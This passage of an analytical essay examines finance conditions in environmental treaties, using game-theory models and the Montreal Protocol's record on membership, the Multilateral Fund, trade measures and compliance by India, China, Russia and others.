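The all-or-nothing rule works better here. If the recipient does nothing until all 8 arrives, each of the four donors would lose 5 by withholding 2. A donor will pay if it expects the other three to pay, but not if it expects one of them to hold back, because its 2 would then be wasted. A fund could remove that risk by collecting the contributions and returning them if the total falls short. Sælen suggests that donors could similarly commit themselves by depositing money in multilateral funds, which would release it only when recipients have cut emissions.

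Treaty designers therefore have to choose between scaling the duty to the finance provided and making it all-or-nothing. Scaling is kinder to the recipient and secures some restraint even when donors pay only part of the total, but it allows each donor to hope that another will pay. An all-or-nothing condition puts more pressure on donors but gives the recipient a stronger motive to declare the total inadequate.

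### Models of conditional commitments

Most models of conditional promises deal with countries that offer to cut emissions if others also cut, with no money involved, but the logic is similar. Suppose each of two countries can cut emissions at a loss of 10 to itself and a gain of 6 to both. A country that cuts alone has a net loss of 4, while each gains 2 if both cut. If the first country promises to cut regardless, the second does best by doing nothing and gaining 6. If the first promises to cut only if the second does, the second gains 2 by cutting and nothing otherwise, so it cuts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses this solution to the dilemma to illustrate the power of conditional commitments.

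A finance condition works only if donors believe the recipient's threat not to act without payment. In the finance example, the threat is believable because the recipient would lose 6 from unpaid restraint. If restraint brought it 12 instead of 4, it would gain 2 without payment, and donors who knew this could ignore the condition.

When researchers apply such models to real countries, the results depend heavily on what else governments are offered. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012) estimated how much emission cuts by one major economy would lower the cost of cuts for the others. They found that costs would fall for everyone, which widens the range of deals that governments might accept. But the savings alone seemed too small to persuade any of them to change policy significantly.

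Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017), in *The Club Approach*, simulated clubs much like Sælen's, except that members offer to cut their own emissions further if another country joins, instead of offering it cash. They assumed that worldwide cuts bring benefits worth three times their cost, that everyone believes the offers and that members carry them out at once. Some clubs also give members better access to each other's markets. The table shows the share of global emissions that each club covers, first without conditional offers and then with them. The column headings give what this access would be worth to each member of a club of the United States and the EU.

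| Founding members | No trade benefit | About 0.3% of GDP | About 0.6% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 → 0 | 41 → 47 | 47 → 77 |
| EU | 0 → 0 | 36 → 50 | 61 → 79 |
| United States and EU | 0 → 50 | 50 → 56 | 61 → 79 |
| China | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 76 |

Conditional offers alone rarely achieve anything. With the smaller trade benefit, they add between 6 and 14 percentage points for every founding group the researchers tried except a group of China alone. The large gains in the last column require a trade benefit well above the 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of GDP that economists had estimated for a real agreement between the United States and the EU. The offers seem to work mainly by persuading countries that were already close to joining. They also moderately deepen members' own cuts.

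Hovi and colleagues left conditions about finance to future research, so their percentages do not estimate what a finance condition would achieve. They also assumed that everyone believes the offers, but the outcome of the worked example depends on whether the offers are believed. In *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) varied credibility in a laboratory game with one leader and three followers. A conditional promise could raise total contributions if it was credible or if carrying it out made a substantial difference to the followers, but only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains.

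Some researchers would use conditions much more. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) argue that countries free-ride under the Paris Agreement because most national pledges are unconditional. The commitments they propose would be binding, unlike the conditions that governments now write into their NDCs.

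### Keeping the aid flowing

So far the recipient's need has been fixed, but a recipient can influence how needy it looks. Jakob Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible* (working paper 1997, journal article 2000) models a donor that cares about the poor and gives more where need is greater. Recipients expect that reducing poverty would bring them less aid, so they have little incentive to do it. Svensson's preliminary statistical work supported this prediction.

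A performance condition helps only if the donor can commit to paying more when things go well than when they go badly. Otherwise the donor will want to relent once it sees the need. Svensson suggests tying aid to specific projects, or giving part of the budget to an agency that is less averse to poverty than the donor and so finds it easier to withhold aid.

Donors also pay anyway for more mundane reasons. Most aid organisations allocate money in one decision and release it in another, according to GSDRC's *Why conditional aid does not work*, a summary of later work by Svensson. Spending the budget becomes a goal in itself, and the chosen country gets its money however it performs. Kilby (2021), in *The political economy of conditionality*, identifies pressure from powerful donors as a possible reason why the World Bank often fails to enforce its conditions.

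*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) applies Svensson's argument to climate money. Recipients have an incentive not to act effectively if acting ineffectively preserves their access to future transfers. For example, a country that finishes closing its coal plants no longer qualifies for help to close them, and a finance condition makes it easier to excuse delaying the closures.

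This fits treaties imperfectly, because Svensson's donor keeps paying out of concern for the poor, while donors in the worked example pay because they want the restraint. They lose 8 whenever they pay and get no restraint, so they have more reason to stop. Recipients' incentive to underperform should therefore be stronger where climate finance also serves as development aid than where a fund pays only for a specific conversion.

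Svensson's later remedy is also hard to apply to these treaties. He would make recipients compete for money, with more going to the countries that use it best. A donor fighting poverty can do that, but donors to an ozone or climate treaty want all the large emitters to show restraint, including those that perform badly.

### Domestic politics and fairness

In nearly all of these models, a country is a single actor with one set of costs and benefits. In practice, the cost of 10 may fall on a coal company and its workers while the payment of 8 goes to the finance ministry. The company then lobbies against the treaty even though the country as a whole gains 2. Underdal and colleagues found that domestic politics tends to give extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter climate policy. On the donor's side, voters pay the 8 now and receive their share of the benefit of 20 over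 decades.

Aklin and colleagues describe recent research suggesting that the main obstacle to climate policy may be the balance of power within countries rather than free-riding between them. If so, a finance condition may matter most for the arguments it gives people inside a government. An environment minister can use promised money to win over colleagues, while opponents can point to money that has not arrived. Researchers have also used surveys to test whether a conditional pledge makes a country look uncommitted and discourages foreign voters from paying.

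Fairness also affects which payments governments will accept. In the worked example, donors gain six times as much as the recipient. A recipient interested only in its own payoff accepts, because a gain of 2 is better than nothing. A recipient that thinks the donors caused the problem may refuse, or may regard the payment of 8 as a debt owed to it and see no reason to do anything in return.

Many models divide the cost of payments according to how much each country benefits. Poor countries are often the most vulnerable to climate change, so these models can have them compensating richer ones. Sælen tested a ban on payments from poorer to richer countries. If the benefits of worldwide emission cuts were only twice their cost, the ban destroyed a club founded by the United States and the EU that had covered 95 per cent of emissions. If the benefits were three times the cost, the club still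 covered 92 per cent under the ban.

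## The record of joining: what brought countries into the ozone treaty

In the simple models, a poor country joins a treaty when the payment on offer exceeds what restraint would cost it. The early years of the ozone treaty seem to fit this pattern. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without a fund or a finance condition, and India and China stayed out. Governments added both in June 1990, and the two countries joined within two years. But the same meeting changed several other terms, and the Protocol had provided for trade restrictions against non-members from the beginning.

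### Why India and China stayed out

India took little interest in ozone at first. Rajan's 1994 doctoral thesis, *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, attributes this partly to India's share of world CFC production, which was below half a per cent. The government did not attend the 1985 Vienna conference that preceded the Protocol, and it sent only an observer to Montreal. The trade restrictions in the Montreal text took the government by surprise.

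India's scientists were in no hurry either. In February 1989 the chief scientific adviser on ozone pointed out that India produced 0.003 kilograms of CFCs per person a year, a hundredth of the 0.3-kilogram limit for developing countries. He thought controls in India would have only "moral and promotional value".

Industry had more at stake. Indian factories made about 7,000 tons of CFCs in 1989 and could have made 15,000. Around 80 per cent of that output went into refrigeration and air conditioning, and a growing middle class was buying more refrigerators. India had also begun to export them to the Soviet Union and the Middle East.

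China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). The two countries used only a small fraction of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals but had 35 per cent of its people. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the Protocol's limits. Rich countries therefore had good reason to want these countries in the treaty, and to want tighter limits once they had joined.

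### The sums asked and offered

At a conference in London in March 1989, India's environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, rejected the Protocol in its existing form. He called its promises of technical help "delightfully vague" and asked for a global fund, arguing that this would be the polluter paying, not charity. China wanted the technology for free. Pfluger quotes a Chinese environmental official who accepted that China's population would suffer most from ozone loss but expected the country to keep making the chemicals, because the call for modernization was irresistible.

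Neither government had yet said how much money it needed. Rajan's account gives the main figures from the next fifteen months.

| Date | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | $2 billion | India's estimate of its own needs: $1.2 billion for new plant and substitutes, $800 million for ten years of running costs |
| September 1989 | $18 billion | A fund for environmental technology in general, which India's prime minister wanted all countries to finance with about 0.1 per cent of GDP |
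| January 1990 | At least $2 billion | A tentative UNEP estimate for all developing countries |
| Early 1990 | $1.2 billion | A separate study of India's costs |
| June 1990 | $160 million, plus $80 million if more countries joined | The offer in London, for three years and all developing countries |

The estimates are hard to reconcile, since India alone accounts for more than half of a total meant to cover more than a hundred countries. Nobody knew at this stage how much money would be enough.

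In the autumn of 1989 India also proposed exempting developing countries from all limits on CFC consumption, with a review by 1999. No government supported this. Other developing countries told India that the exemption would be hard to justify given the scientific evidence, though they agreed to refuse a faster phase-out unless they received money and technology. Their response suggests that they did not mainly want an excuse for inaction, since the exemption would have suited that aim better than the finance condition they eventually got. But they may also have judged that donors would never accept the exemption.

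In November 1989 the developing countries proposed linking their compliance to finance and technology. The United States offered a programme of assistance but did not commit to an amount. By March 1990 donors had broadly agreed to a fund, but in May the United States announced that existing World Bank money should be enough. Some officials in Washington feared that a separate ozone fund would lead to similar demands over global warming. Politicians from both parties, CFC manufacturers, other donors and Margaret Thatcher all pressed the Bush administration to reconsider, and it gave way shortly before the London meeting.

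India and China had meanwhile agreed to consult each other before either joined. Press reports that an Indian firm had won a contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq alarmed European delegates. India's delegates had known nothing about the contract, but replied that it showed how urgent an agreement was. Rajan nonetheless considers India's bargaining fairly moderate, because its officials accepted that ozone loss was a shared problem and did not expect to hold out for long.

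### The London package and the decisions to join

Shortly before the London meeting, only 26 of the 130 developing countries that qualified for special treatment had joined the Protocol. British and UNEP officials made clear that they would judge the meeting by whether most of the others joined, especially India and China. Donors held back $80 million of the new fund's money until more countries joined, with those two particularly in mind.

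Even with that addition, the Multilateral Fund would have only $80 million a year for the whole developing world. India estimated its costs alone at an average of $200 million a year. In London, India got at best a small first instalment, with a promise that the Fund would meet India's agreed costs later.

The finance condition may have mattered most as protection in case the rest did not come. The last days of the negotiations support this interpretation. India, China and Malaysia wanted a guarantee that companies would transfer the technology for making CFC substitutes. Donors replied that private firms owned the technology and that governments could not force them to transfer it. The developing countries then argued that they faced constraints too, and that the treaty should recognise this. Donors disliked the proposed clause because it might create a legal loophole, but they accepted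 a version of it on the final day. On Rajan's account, the clause was partly a substitute for the guarantee that donors would not give.

Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, promised in London to recommend the amended Protocol to her government. She told a newspaper afterwards that India had agreed "because the developed countries agreed to all our conditions". But she said that India could not have stayed out for long, and that "some years later we could have been forced to sign it without any concessions".

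Both remarks could be true. The trade restrictions may have made it likely that India would eventually join, while the money and the clause determined when and on what terms. But Gandhi was defending a deal at home, which gave her a reason to make the alternative look bad.

China joined in June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Pfluger says both countries signed in June 1990, but by then India's minister had only promised to recommend joining. The London Amendment came into force on 10 August 1992, so the finance condition was not yet binding when either country joined. The Fund had been operating on an interim basis since January 1991. China may have been content to join with only the funding in place, though both governments could expect the finance condition to take effect soon.

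### How the trade measures worked

Article 4 of the Protocol restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members from 1990, and stop exporting these chemicals to them from 1993. The 1987 text imposed the export ban only on developing-country members, and the London meeting extended it to all members after India complained. Article 4 also required members to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those products from non-members.

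A country without CFC factories would therefore lose its supplies if it stayed out, and a country with factories would lose customers. The threat also grew as more countries joined. If an outsider sold the same number of refrigerators to each of ten countries, it would stand to lose a fifth of those exports when two of the countries were members, and four-fifths when eight were. India was exposed because it exported refrigerators and hoped to export CFCs as well.

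A country could avoid the trade restrictions without joining if it submitted data showing that it already met the Protocol's limits, and the members then agreed to exempt it. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the Implementation Committee had considered data from 22 states and found the data from 13 good enough for an exemption. But these were the limits for developed countries, so a developing country that wanted to keep trading while its CFC use grew had to join. An exempt outsider also received nothing from the Fund.

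Victor was unsure whether members would enforce the restrictions, but this may not have mattered much to whether countries joined. Indian officials expected rich countries to keep up the pressure until India gave in, and Gandhi's remark about being forced to sign suggests that she took that pressure seriously.

### The ten-year delay

The grace period may also explain why countries joined. A developing country that joined kept its access to members' markets and could still delay its cuts for a decade.

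The delay alone, though, cannot explain the timing, because it was already in the 1987 text and 104 of the 130 eligible countries had not taken it up by the middle of 1990. It probably made the other incentives more effective, since a government that feared trade restrictions in 1993 could avoid them at very little immediate cost.

Some theorists think the delay was a mistake. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game theory paper, describes the delay as a source of instability in the agreement. The paper also argues that developing countries could have obtained more, because they were in a strong position to bargain over payments.

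A long delay could tempt a country to enjoy a decade of membership and then withdraw just before its cuts began. The negotiators in Montreal seem to have anticipated this. Rajan notes that the 1987 text allowed developed countries to withdraw but not developing ones. India objected, and the London meeting gave every member the right to withdraw. That change may also have encouraged countries to join, since they could leave if the money did not arrive.

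### Victor's and Pfluger's explanations

Victor concludes that so many developing countries belonged to the Protocol mainly because of the threat of trade sanctions combined with the Fund's promise to pay their costs. He does not include the finance condition in this explanation. His essay is about how the Protocol handles non-compliance, and it draws on interviews and official documents. His remark on membership is an informed judgement that he does not test against the record of who joined when.

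He adds that many countries joined to avoid the sanctions without knowing how they would meet their obligations. He warns that if donors restricted access to the Fund too severely, an important group of countries might go back to making and using the chemicals outside the treaty. This implies he did not expect the threat of trade sanctions to keep the larger producers in the treaty without the Fund's money.

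Pfluger looks only at China and India and gives more weight to payments, in which he includes both the Fund and technology transfer. He argues that the Chinese government cared most about economic growth, and so wanted its industries to get substitutes early and keep selling to countries inside the treaty. China's environment agency also hoped to gain staff and influence by running the Fund's projects, and Chinese scientists had been concerned about ozone since at least 1986.

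India had far less domestic support. Two-thirds of its users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, and the government did not know how to find them all, let alone regulate them. Many people also feared becoming dependent on foreign companies for substitutes. Pfluger concludes that India joined because membership was the best way to get the payments and avoid sanctions.

This does not quite support his broader conclusion that payments were the dominant factor in both countries. Sanctions are half of his explanation for India, and he has no method for comparing the two halves. His account of China is more informative because it distinguishes between industries. Refrigerator makers earned substantial export revenue, so they had reason to switch to substitutes even without a subsidy. The foam industry sold mainly to Chinese customers, so it faced no pressure from foreign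 markets, and its motive to change came from the Fund. If one country's industries responded to different incentives, its government probably did too.

India and China are also unusual because they had their own factories and very large home markets. A small country that imported all its CFCs had more to lose from an export ban and less to gain from the Fund. Such a country might have joined because of the trade measures alone, even if India and China would not have.

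### What the statistical studies add

Economists have tried to explain membership with data on many countries, though most have instead asked whether governments took account of what other governments were doing.

The earliest work concerns the richer countries that acted first. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in how far countries cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s. They thought the same factors explained early participation in the treaty. On this view, the first members mostly promised what they would have done anyway. But Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good?*, showed that the published version of this analysis relied largely on imputed emissions data, which are estimates used to fill gaps. The method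 used to fill the gaps can easily create an apparent link between income and emission cuts.

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, studied the decision to ratify using a correlated probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no decision while allowing one country's choice to depend on others' choices. They rejected free-riding as a reason for not ratifying, so countries did not seem to be staying out to benefit from other countries' restraint. They also found little evidence that a country followed its largest trading partners.

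This is only indirect evidence against the trade explanation, which implies that a country should feel more pressure once its main customers have joined. A country's largest trading partner overall may not be the one that sells it CFCs or buys its refrigerators. Governments could also see the restrictions coming and join before their partners did. The Fund offered to pay each developing country's agreed costs whatever its neighbours did, so the Fund's influence would not show up as a link between countries' decisions to join.

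Later studies examine when countries ratified as well as whether they did. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. Ratifications speed up if one country's entry makes joining more attractive to the rest, and slow down if it makes free-riding more attractive. Wagner fitted this model to the ratification dates for the Montreal Protocol and two kinds of economic treaty, then simulated how the dates would change under different assumptions about why countries affect one another.

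Trade measures are an obvious reason why one country's entry would hasten another's, but imitation or diplomatic pressure could produce the same pattern. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) extends the approach to global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. Its model allows countries to leave as well as join, and to be uncertain about how much they gain when others ratify. The simulations show that mechanisms that make each entry encourage the next can bring a treaty to full membership sooner.

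Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman examine another kind of trade pressure, regional trade agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. These agreements offer better access to particular markets in return for joining the Protocol, whereas under Article 4 every outsider risks losing trade. The researchers combined data on the agreements with ratification dates in a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that a country that has not yet ratified will do so at a given time.

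None of these studies was designed to compare the Fund with the trade measures, and none estimates the effect of the finance condition.

### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the clause

Membership grew much faster after June 1990, but several changes came at once, so nobody can credit the growth to any one of them. The treaty gained the finance condition, the Fund and stricter trade measures. Developing countries also gained more voting power and the right to withdraw, and the CFC timetable now ended in a complete phase-out instead of a 50 per cent cut.

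The evidence that CFCs destroyed ozone had also become much stronger by 1990, and substitutes for CFCs were improving. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) found that the Protocol's restrictions had caused a substantial increase in research and innovation on these substitutes. A country that joined in 1992 was therefore giving up less than one that joined in 1988.

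The record before the London meeting is a weak test of whether trade measures would have worked without money. Only a fifth of eligible developing countries had joined by then, which suggests that the threat of trade measures was not enough, but the ban on exports to countries outside the treaty was still more than two years away. Everybody also knew from early 1989 that a fund was under discussion, so even a government that would have joined without one had good reason to wait.

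Comparing countries might better separate the effect of the Fund's money from that of trade. If the Fund was decisive, countries facing large and expensive conversions should have joined soonest after 1990. If trade was decisive, the earliest to join should have been those that depended most on treaty members for CFCs or export sales. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the finance condition, because that condition applied to every Article 5 Party on the same terms.

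A few countries faced the trade measures without the Fund's money, the delay or the protection of the clause. Victor describes several former communist states in this position. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were ineligible for the Fund and owed it about half of the $119 million in unpaid contributions. They were still members of the treaty, although the Soviet Union had joined in 1988, before its economy collapsed. Victor also mentions Cyprus and Slovenia, which lost their eligibility because they used too much of the chemicals per person. Both intended to comply anyway, but they also wanted to join the European Union. These cases show that some countries did not need the Fund or the clause as a reason to belong, but they provide little evidence of what a poorer country would have done.

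### The climate convention as a comparison

The UNFCCC also became nearly universal, although it does not restrict trade with non-members. China ratified it in January 1993, about eight months after governments adopted it, and India followed that November. China had joined the ozone treaty one year after the London meeting and India two years after, or almost four and five years after the original text.

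| | Ozone treaty, 1987 to mid-1990 | Ozone treaty after London | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for developing countries | General promises | A fund with a three-year budget | Promised, but with no fixed amount |
| Finance condition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Yes, but only partly in effect | Yes, and stricter | No |
| Duties of developing countries | CFC limits after ten years | An end to CFC use after a delay | Reports and programmes, with no emission limits |
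| Developing-country membership | 26 of 130 | Nearly universal | Nearly universal |

The comparison shows that a treaty can attract almost every country without threatening their trade, at least if it requires little of them. That makes it hard to argue that only trade measures bring developing countries into environmental treaties.

We cannot infer from the climate treaty's membership that the finance condition attracted anyone, because a treaty that asks so little is easy to join with or without such a clause. Nor can we infer whether nearly every country would have joined the ozone treaty without trade measures, because ending CFC use was a much more demanding promise. The negotiations also differed. Rajan argues that developing countries learned from the ozone talks to take part from the start, and they did so on climate, so they had less to object to when the text was finished.

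A more useful comparison would be a treaty with a finance condition and costly, specific duties but little pressure on outsiders. The Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals comes closer to this than the UNFCCC does. It requires members to ban or restrict named substances, but lets them keep exporting some of these to outsiders that provide certain assurances. However, its finance condition and funding arrangements were adopted together too, so it would be hard, even with a careful study of who joined and when, to separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the money.

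## The record of compliance: was the ozone clause used as an excuse?

Developing countries might have used the ozone treaty's finance condition as an excuse in two periods. In the early 1990s the money was badly late, but they did not yet have to cut anything. From 1999 they had firm limits on CFCs, but by then the Multilateral Fund was paying out far more.

### The unpaid pledges of the early 1990s

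By October 1994, donors had pledged $393 million to the Fund for the years 1991 to 1994, according to Duval. The Fund had received $216 million and disbursed $25 million to projects, about 6 percent of the amount pledged.

Donors were only partly to blame. The Fund was holding $191 million it had received but not disbursed, more than the $177 million donors still owed. Officials cited slow project approvals as well as late contributions, though some people suspected that rich countries were not really committed. A year earlier, a delegate had complained about the lag between approval and payment, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). The cause of the delay made little difference to a government waiting for a grant, or under Article 5(5), which depends on whether financial cooperation was effective, not on who was at fault.

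The arrears soon looked less serious. Duval reports that donors paid about 88 per cent of their contributions for 1991 to 1995. Victor, writing in 1996, puts the unpaid amount higher, at 22 per cent of the agreed total, but says that all the major contributors had paid their shares. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the debt, and Italy and Portugal were the only OECD members that persistently failed to pay.

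Disbursement improved much more. The Fund had provided over $3 billion by late 2014, according to UNEP, and had disbursed about 76% of the money pledged by the end of 2025, according to its own totals.

### What India and China threatened

In October 1994 India threatened to leave the Protocol unless developed countries honoured their commitments to the Fund. Eleven months earlier, Kamal Nath of India, who had presided over the previous Meeting of the Parties, had told governments that fears that the Fund would be unworkable had proved unfounded.

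India could not have left the Protocol quickly. Duval explains that a country must wait four years after the Protocol takes effect for it before giving notice, and that the withdrawal takes effect a year later. India joined in June 1992, so the earliest it could have left was the second half of 1997. India stayed in the end, but if it had left, it would have faced the trade restrictions on non-members.

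China did not threaten to leave the ozone treaty, but it said that it could not meet its commitments without more money and technology. The government estimated that replacing CFCs in refrigerator production would cost $260 million. In 1996 China's environment agency reported a strategy for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, while state planners aimed for a 30 per cent increase in refrigerators that used CFCs.

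China was still in its ten-year grace period and did not yet have to cut anything, so this may not have been the standing excuse it looks like. The treaty even gave China a reason to expand, because its later limits would depend on its average use from 1995 to 1997. Filling more refrigerators with CFCs in 1996 could raise the amount it could use after 1999, whether or not the planners had this in mind. Nath had pointed to a related problem in 1993, when he asked governments to revisit the rules so that cutting before 1997 would not disrupt a developing country's industrial strategy.

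Other developing countries also linked their efforts to the Fund. In 1993 several said they hoped to meet or exceed the Protocol's requirements, provided they received enough money and technology. At the Meetings of 1995, 1996 and 1997, their representatives warned that phase-outs would be late and said that progress depended on donors paying in full. One delegate argued that donors in arrears were themselves in breach of the treaty.

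These statements are weak evidence about compliance, because developing countries had no required CFC cuts until 1999. A government risks almost nothing by saying that it may not be able to do something several years from now. The statements make more sense as bargaining over the Fund's budget. Several countries set out their conditions in 1993, at the same Meeting that was discussing a proposal to give the Fund $510 million for the next three years, more than twice its first budget.

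### Whether anyone filed a notice

Article 5(6) allowed a country to give notice that it could not comply for lack of money, but there is no clear case of a country doing so. Victor describes the Implementation Committee's cases up to the end of 1995 and mentions no such notice. Duval recommends that developing countries give such notice but cites no example of one that did.

Ten years later, *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009) describes Article 5(6) as a special procedure that works without the Committee, again without citing a case. The recommendations from the Committee's last meeting of 2025, in UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, don't mention one either.

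Notices were probably rare, if any were filed. A successful one would have set an important precedent, and lawyers who wrote about the clause would have had good reason to cite it. But the evidence above doesn't rule notices out, because they bypass the Committee and might leave no trace in its work. To settle the question, somebody would have to go through the reports of every Meeting since the London Amendment came into force in 1992.

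This would be surprising if developing countries had wanted an excuse, because the treaty gave them a formal one with a low standard of proof and immediate protection. Events after 1999 suggest why they didn't need it.

### Once the limits applied

Developing countries began their freeze on CFCs in 1999, as edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* reported. From then on the number of countries in non-compliance rose steadily, according to Treves and colleagues. In 2002 the Implementation Committee decided it needed three days per meeting instead of one. In November 2003 it sent the Meeting of the Parties 33 recommendations on non-compliance, and the Meeting adopted them all unchanged.

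Most cases began when the Secretariat checked countries' reports. Many concerned missing data rather than excessive use of the chemicals. According to Treves and colleagues, the developing countries that failed to report did so because they lacked money and technical capacity.

In 2006 Botswana had not complied and was still waiting for assistance from one of the agencies that carry out the Fund's projects. The Committee did not release Botswana from its obligation, and asked it to go on working with the agencies "as a matter of urgency". Treves and colleagues report that the Committee was generally more tolerant when promised aid had not arrived, and that it pressed both the country and the agency to resolve the problem.

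So a shortage of money counted as a mitigating circumstance within the ordinary procedure. A country that missed its limit would normally submit a plan with dated targets for returning to compliance, and the Committee would monitor its progress. Meanwhile, the country usually kept its funding and received a warning that the Parties might take stronger measures if it fell behind. As of 2009, the Parties had never deprived a country of aid or suspended its treaty rights.

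This probably explains the lack of notices better than any principled reluctance to use the clause. A notice would have protected a country from a procedure that mostly offered help and extra time. The procedure also set a deadline, which a standing excuse doesn't have.

Developing countries had ended nearly all their CFC use by the 2010 deadline, apart from exempt uses such as asthma inhalers. China and India stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses early, in 2007 and 2008. This record depends on figures that governments report, and Victor noted in 1996 that the Committee had never tried to check them. Scientists later found that emissions of one CFC had risen again after 2012, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. That looks like a failure to enforce the ban rather than a claim that the ban no longer applied.

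The Committee has had few recent cases. At its last meeting of 2025, it dealt with six countries that had exceeded their limits. Four of them (Mali, North Korea, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia) were among the more than 140 Article 5 Parties. The other two, Israel and Tajikistan, had no claim on the Multilateral Fund, and Israel had reported itself.

North Korea had the most serious record. It had promised to consume no more than 58.00 tonnes of controlled chemicals in 2021, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, but it consumed 58.03, and the Committee asked it to explain. It then missed its targets in 2023 and 2024 by unspecified amounts. The Committee reminded it that other countries might stop supplying it with the chemicals.

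### Arguing about the figures

A government that wants looser obligations can also try to change the figures that determine them. In 1995 Kuwait and Lebanon reported data that put them above the consumption threshold for Article 5 status, which meant they would have lost the Fund's money and the later deadlines. According to Victor, Kuwait blamed a typographical error, Lebanon disputed the population figures, and both ended up back below the threshold.

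Governments are now doing something similar with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Each country's future limits depend on its consumption from 2020 to 2022, so a country that can show it used more in those years than it first reported may use more for decades. In late 2025 the Committee supported requests from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil, Guinea and Morocco to revise their figures, but found that Armenia and Somalia had not provided enough evidence. Both were on the agenda again at the next meeting, along with Belize, Mali and South Africa, according to UNEP.

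Some of these revisions are no doubt honest corrections, since many countries have trouble collecting the data. But a country that obtains a higher baseline gains lasting relief without making any claim about donors. It does have to support its request with documents, which limits how far it can exaggerate.

### Withholding money from recipients

The Fund's money also depended on what recipients did. In 1994 the Parties decided to cut off funding to developing countries that failed to report their baseline data within a year of having a national programme approved and starting projects to strengthen the responsible offices. The data were needed to calculate a country's limits and confirm that it qualified for Article 5 status. At the time, 51 developing countries had not reported them.

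Mauritania was one of the countries that kept failing to report their data. The Implementation Committee eventually recommended withdrawing Mauritania's Article 5 status, and the country sent the data within days, just before the Meeting of the Parties was due to adopt the decision.

This is the clearest example of a performance condition working, but it has limits. Mauritania risked losing its Article 5 status, and with it both a grant and the ten-year delay. The Committee was also asking only for figures, which outside consultants often compiled at the Fund's expense, and a government might respond differently if it had to close a factory.

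The condition did not cover annual data, and compliance with annual reporting was much worse. In 1995 about half of all Parties had yet to report their figures for 1993. The threat may not explain the difference, because the Fund was also paying countries to collect their baseline data. Victor thinks these projects influenced developing countries much more than the Committee did.

Victor wanted donors to use such threats sparingly, partly because they might drive countries out of the treaty. He thought the threat might work in extreme cases but would be hard to apply to a country that was trying to comply and had run into unexpected problems. Such a country might need patience and more money. He also pointed to the distrust and evasion that had accompanied the International Monetary Fund's loan conditions. He added that the threat was useless against countries that took no money from the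 Multilateral Fund.

### Russia, Belarus and Ukraine

Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had none of the Article 5 Parties' advantages, so they had to eliminate almost all use of CFCs by January 1996. Together with Bulgaria and Poland, they asked for five more years.

Russia wanted the Meeting of the Parties to decide on the request directly. The request went instead to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as five countries reporting that they would not comply. The Committee then considered each country separately, because Bulgaria and Poland might still comply in 1996.

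The money for the other three came from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that supports several environmental treaties. Before approving more projects, the Facility wanted the Committee and the Parties to accept each country's plan for returning to compliance. The Committee at first found all three plans inadequate and asked for more technical detail and a clearer political commitment. Russia had ignored repeated requests even for estimates of its baseline data, but now supplied the full data because the Committee would not approve its plan without them.

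In December 1995 the Parties decided that a country would have to settle any questions about its reports or actions with the Committee before receiving further payments. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the Parties adopted the decision by what Treves and colleagues call "consensus minus one".

Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, after about as long as it had originally asked for, but it spent those years under supervision and with its funding at stake.

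Russia, unlike the developing countries, had no finance condition to invoke, yet it argued that it could not comply without help and was given both help and time. Botswana, which did have a finance condition, got much the same treatment. Governments evidently do not need a clause like Article 5(5) to plead a lack of money, and the ozone treaty's members listened to the plea either way.

### Stricter controls in return for funding

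Developing countries made more use of the link between money and obligations when governments wanted to tighten the treaty. In 2007 the Parties brought forward the final phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) in developing countries from 2040 to 2030. HCFCs were early substitutes for CFCs and damage ozone less than CFCs do.

The same decision provided that the Fund's money would be "stable and sufficient to meet all the agreed incremental costs" of the faster schedule. Treves and colleagues report that negotiators regarded adequate funding as a precondition for approving the new controls.

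The voting rules gave developing countries a strong position. A faster timetable for a chemical already in the treaty binds every member, including those that vote against it, but it cannot pass without a majority of the Article 5 Parties. Duval suggested in 1999 that these countries could form a coalition to block such changes and press donors to pay. A government can vote against a new obligation without having to prove anything about past funding.

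The treaty did not cover HFCs, so governments adopted an amendment in Kigali in 2016 to add them. An amendment binds only countries that ratify it, so a developing country could also wait to see whether the money came before ratifying.

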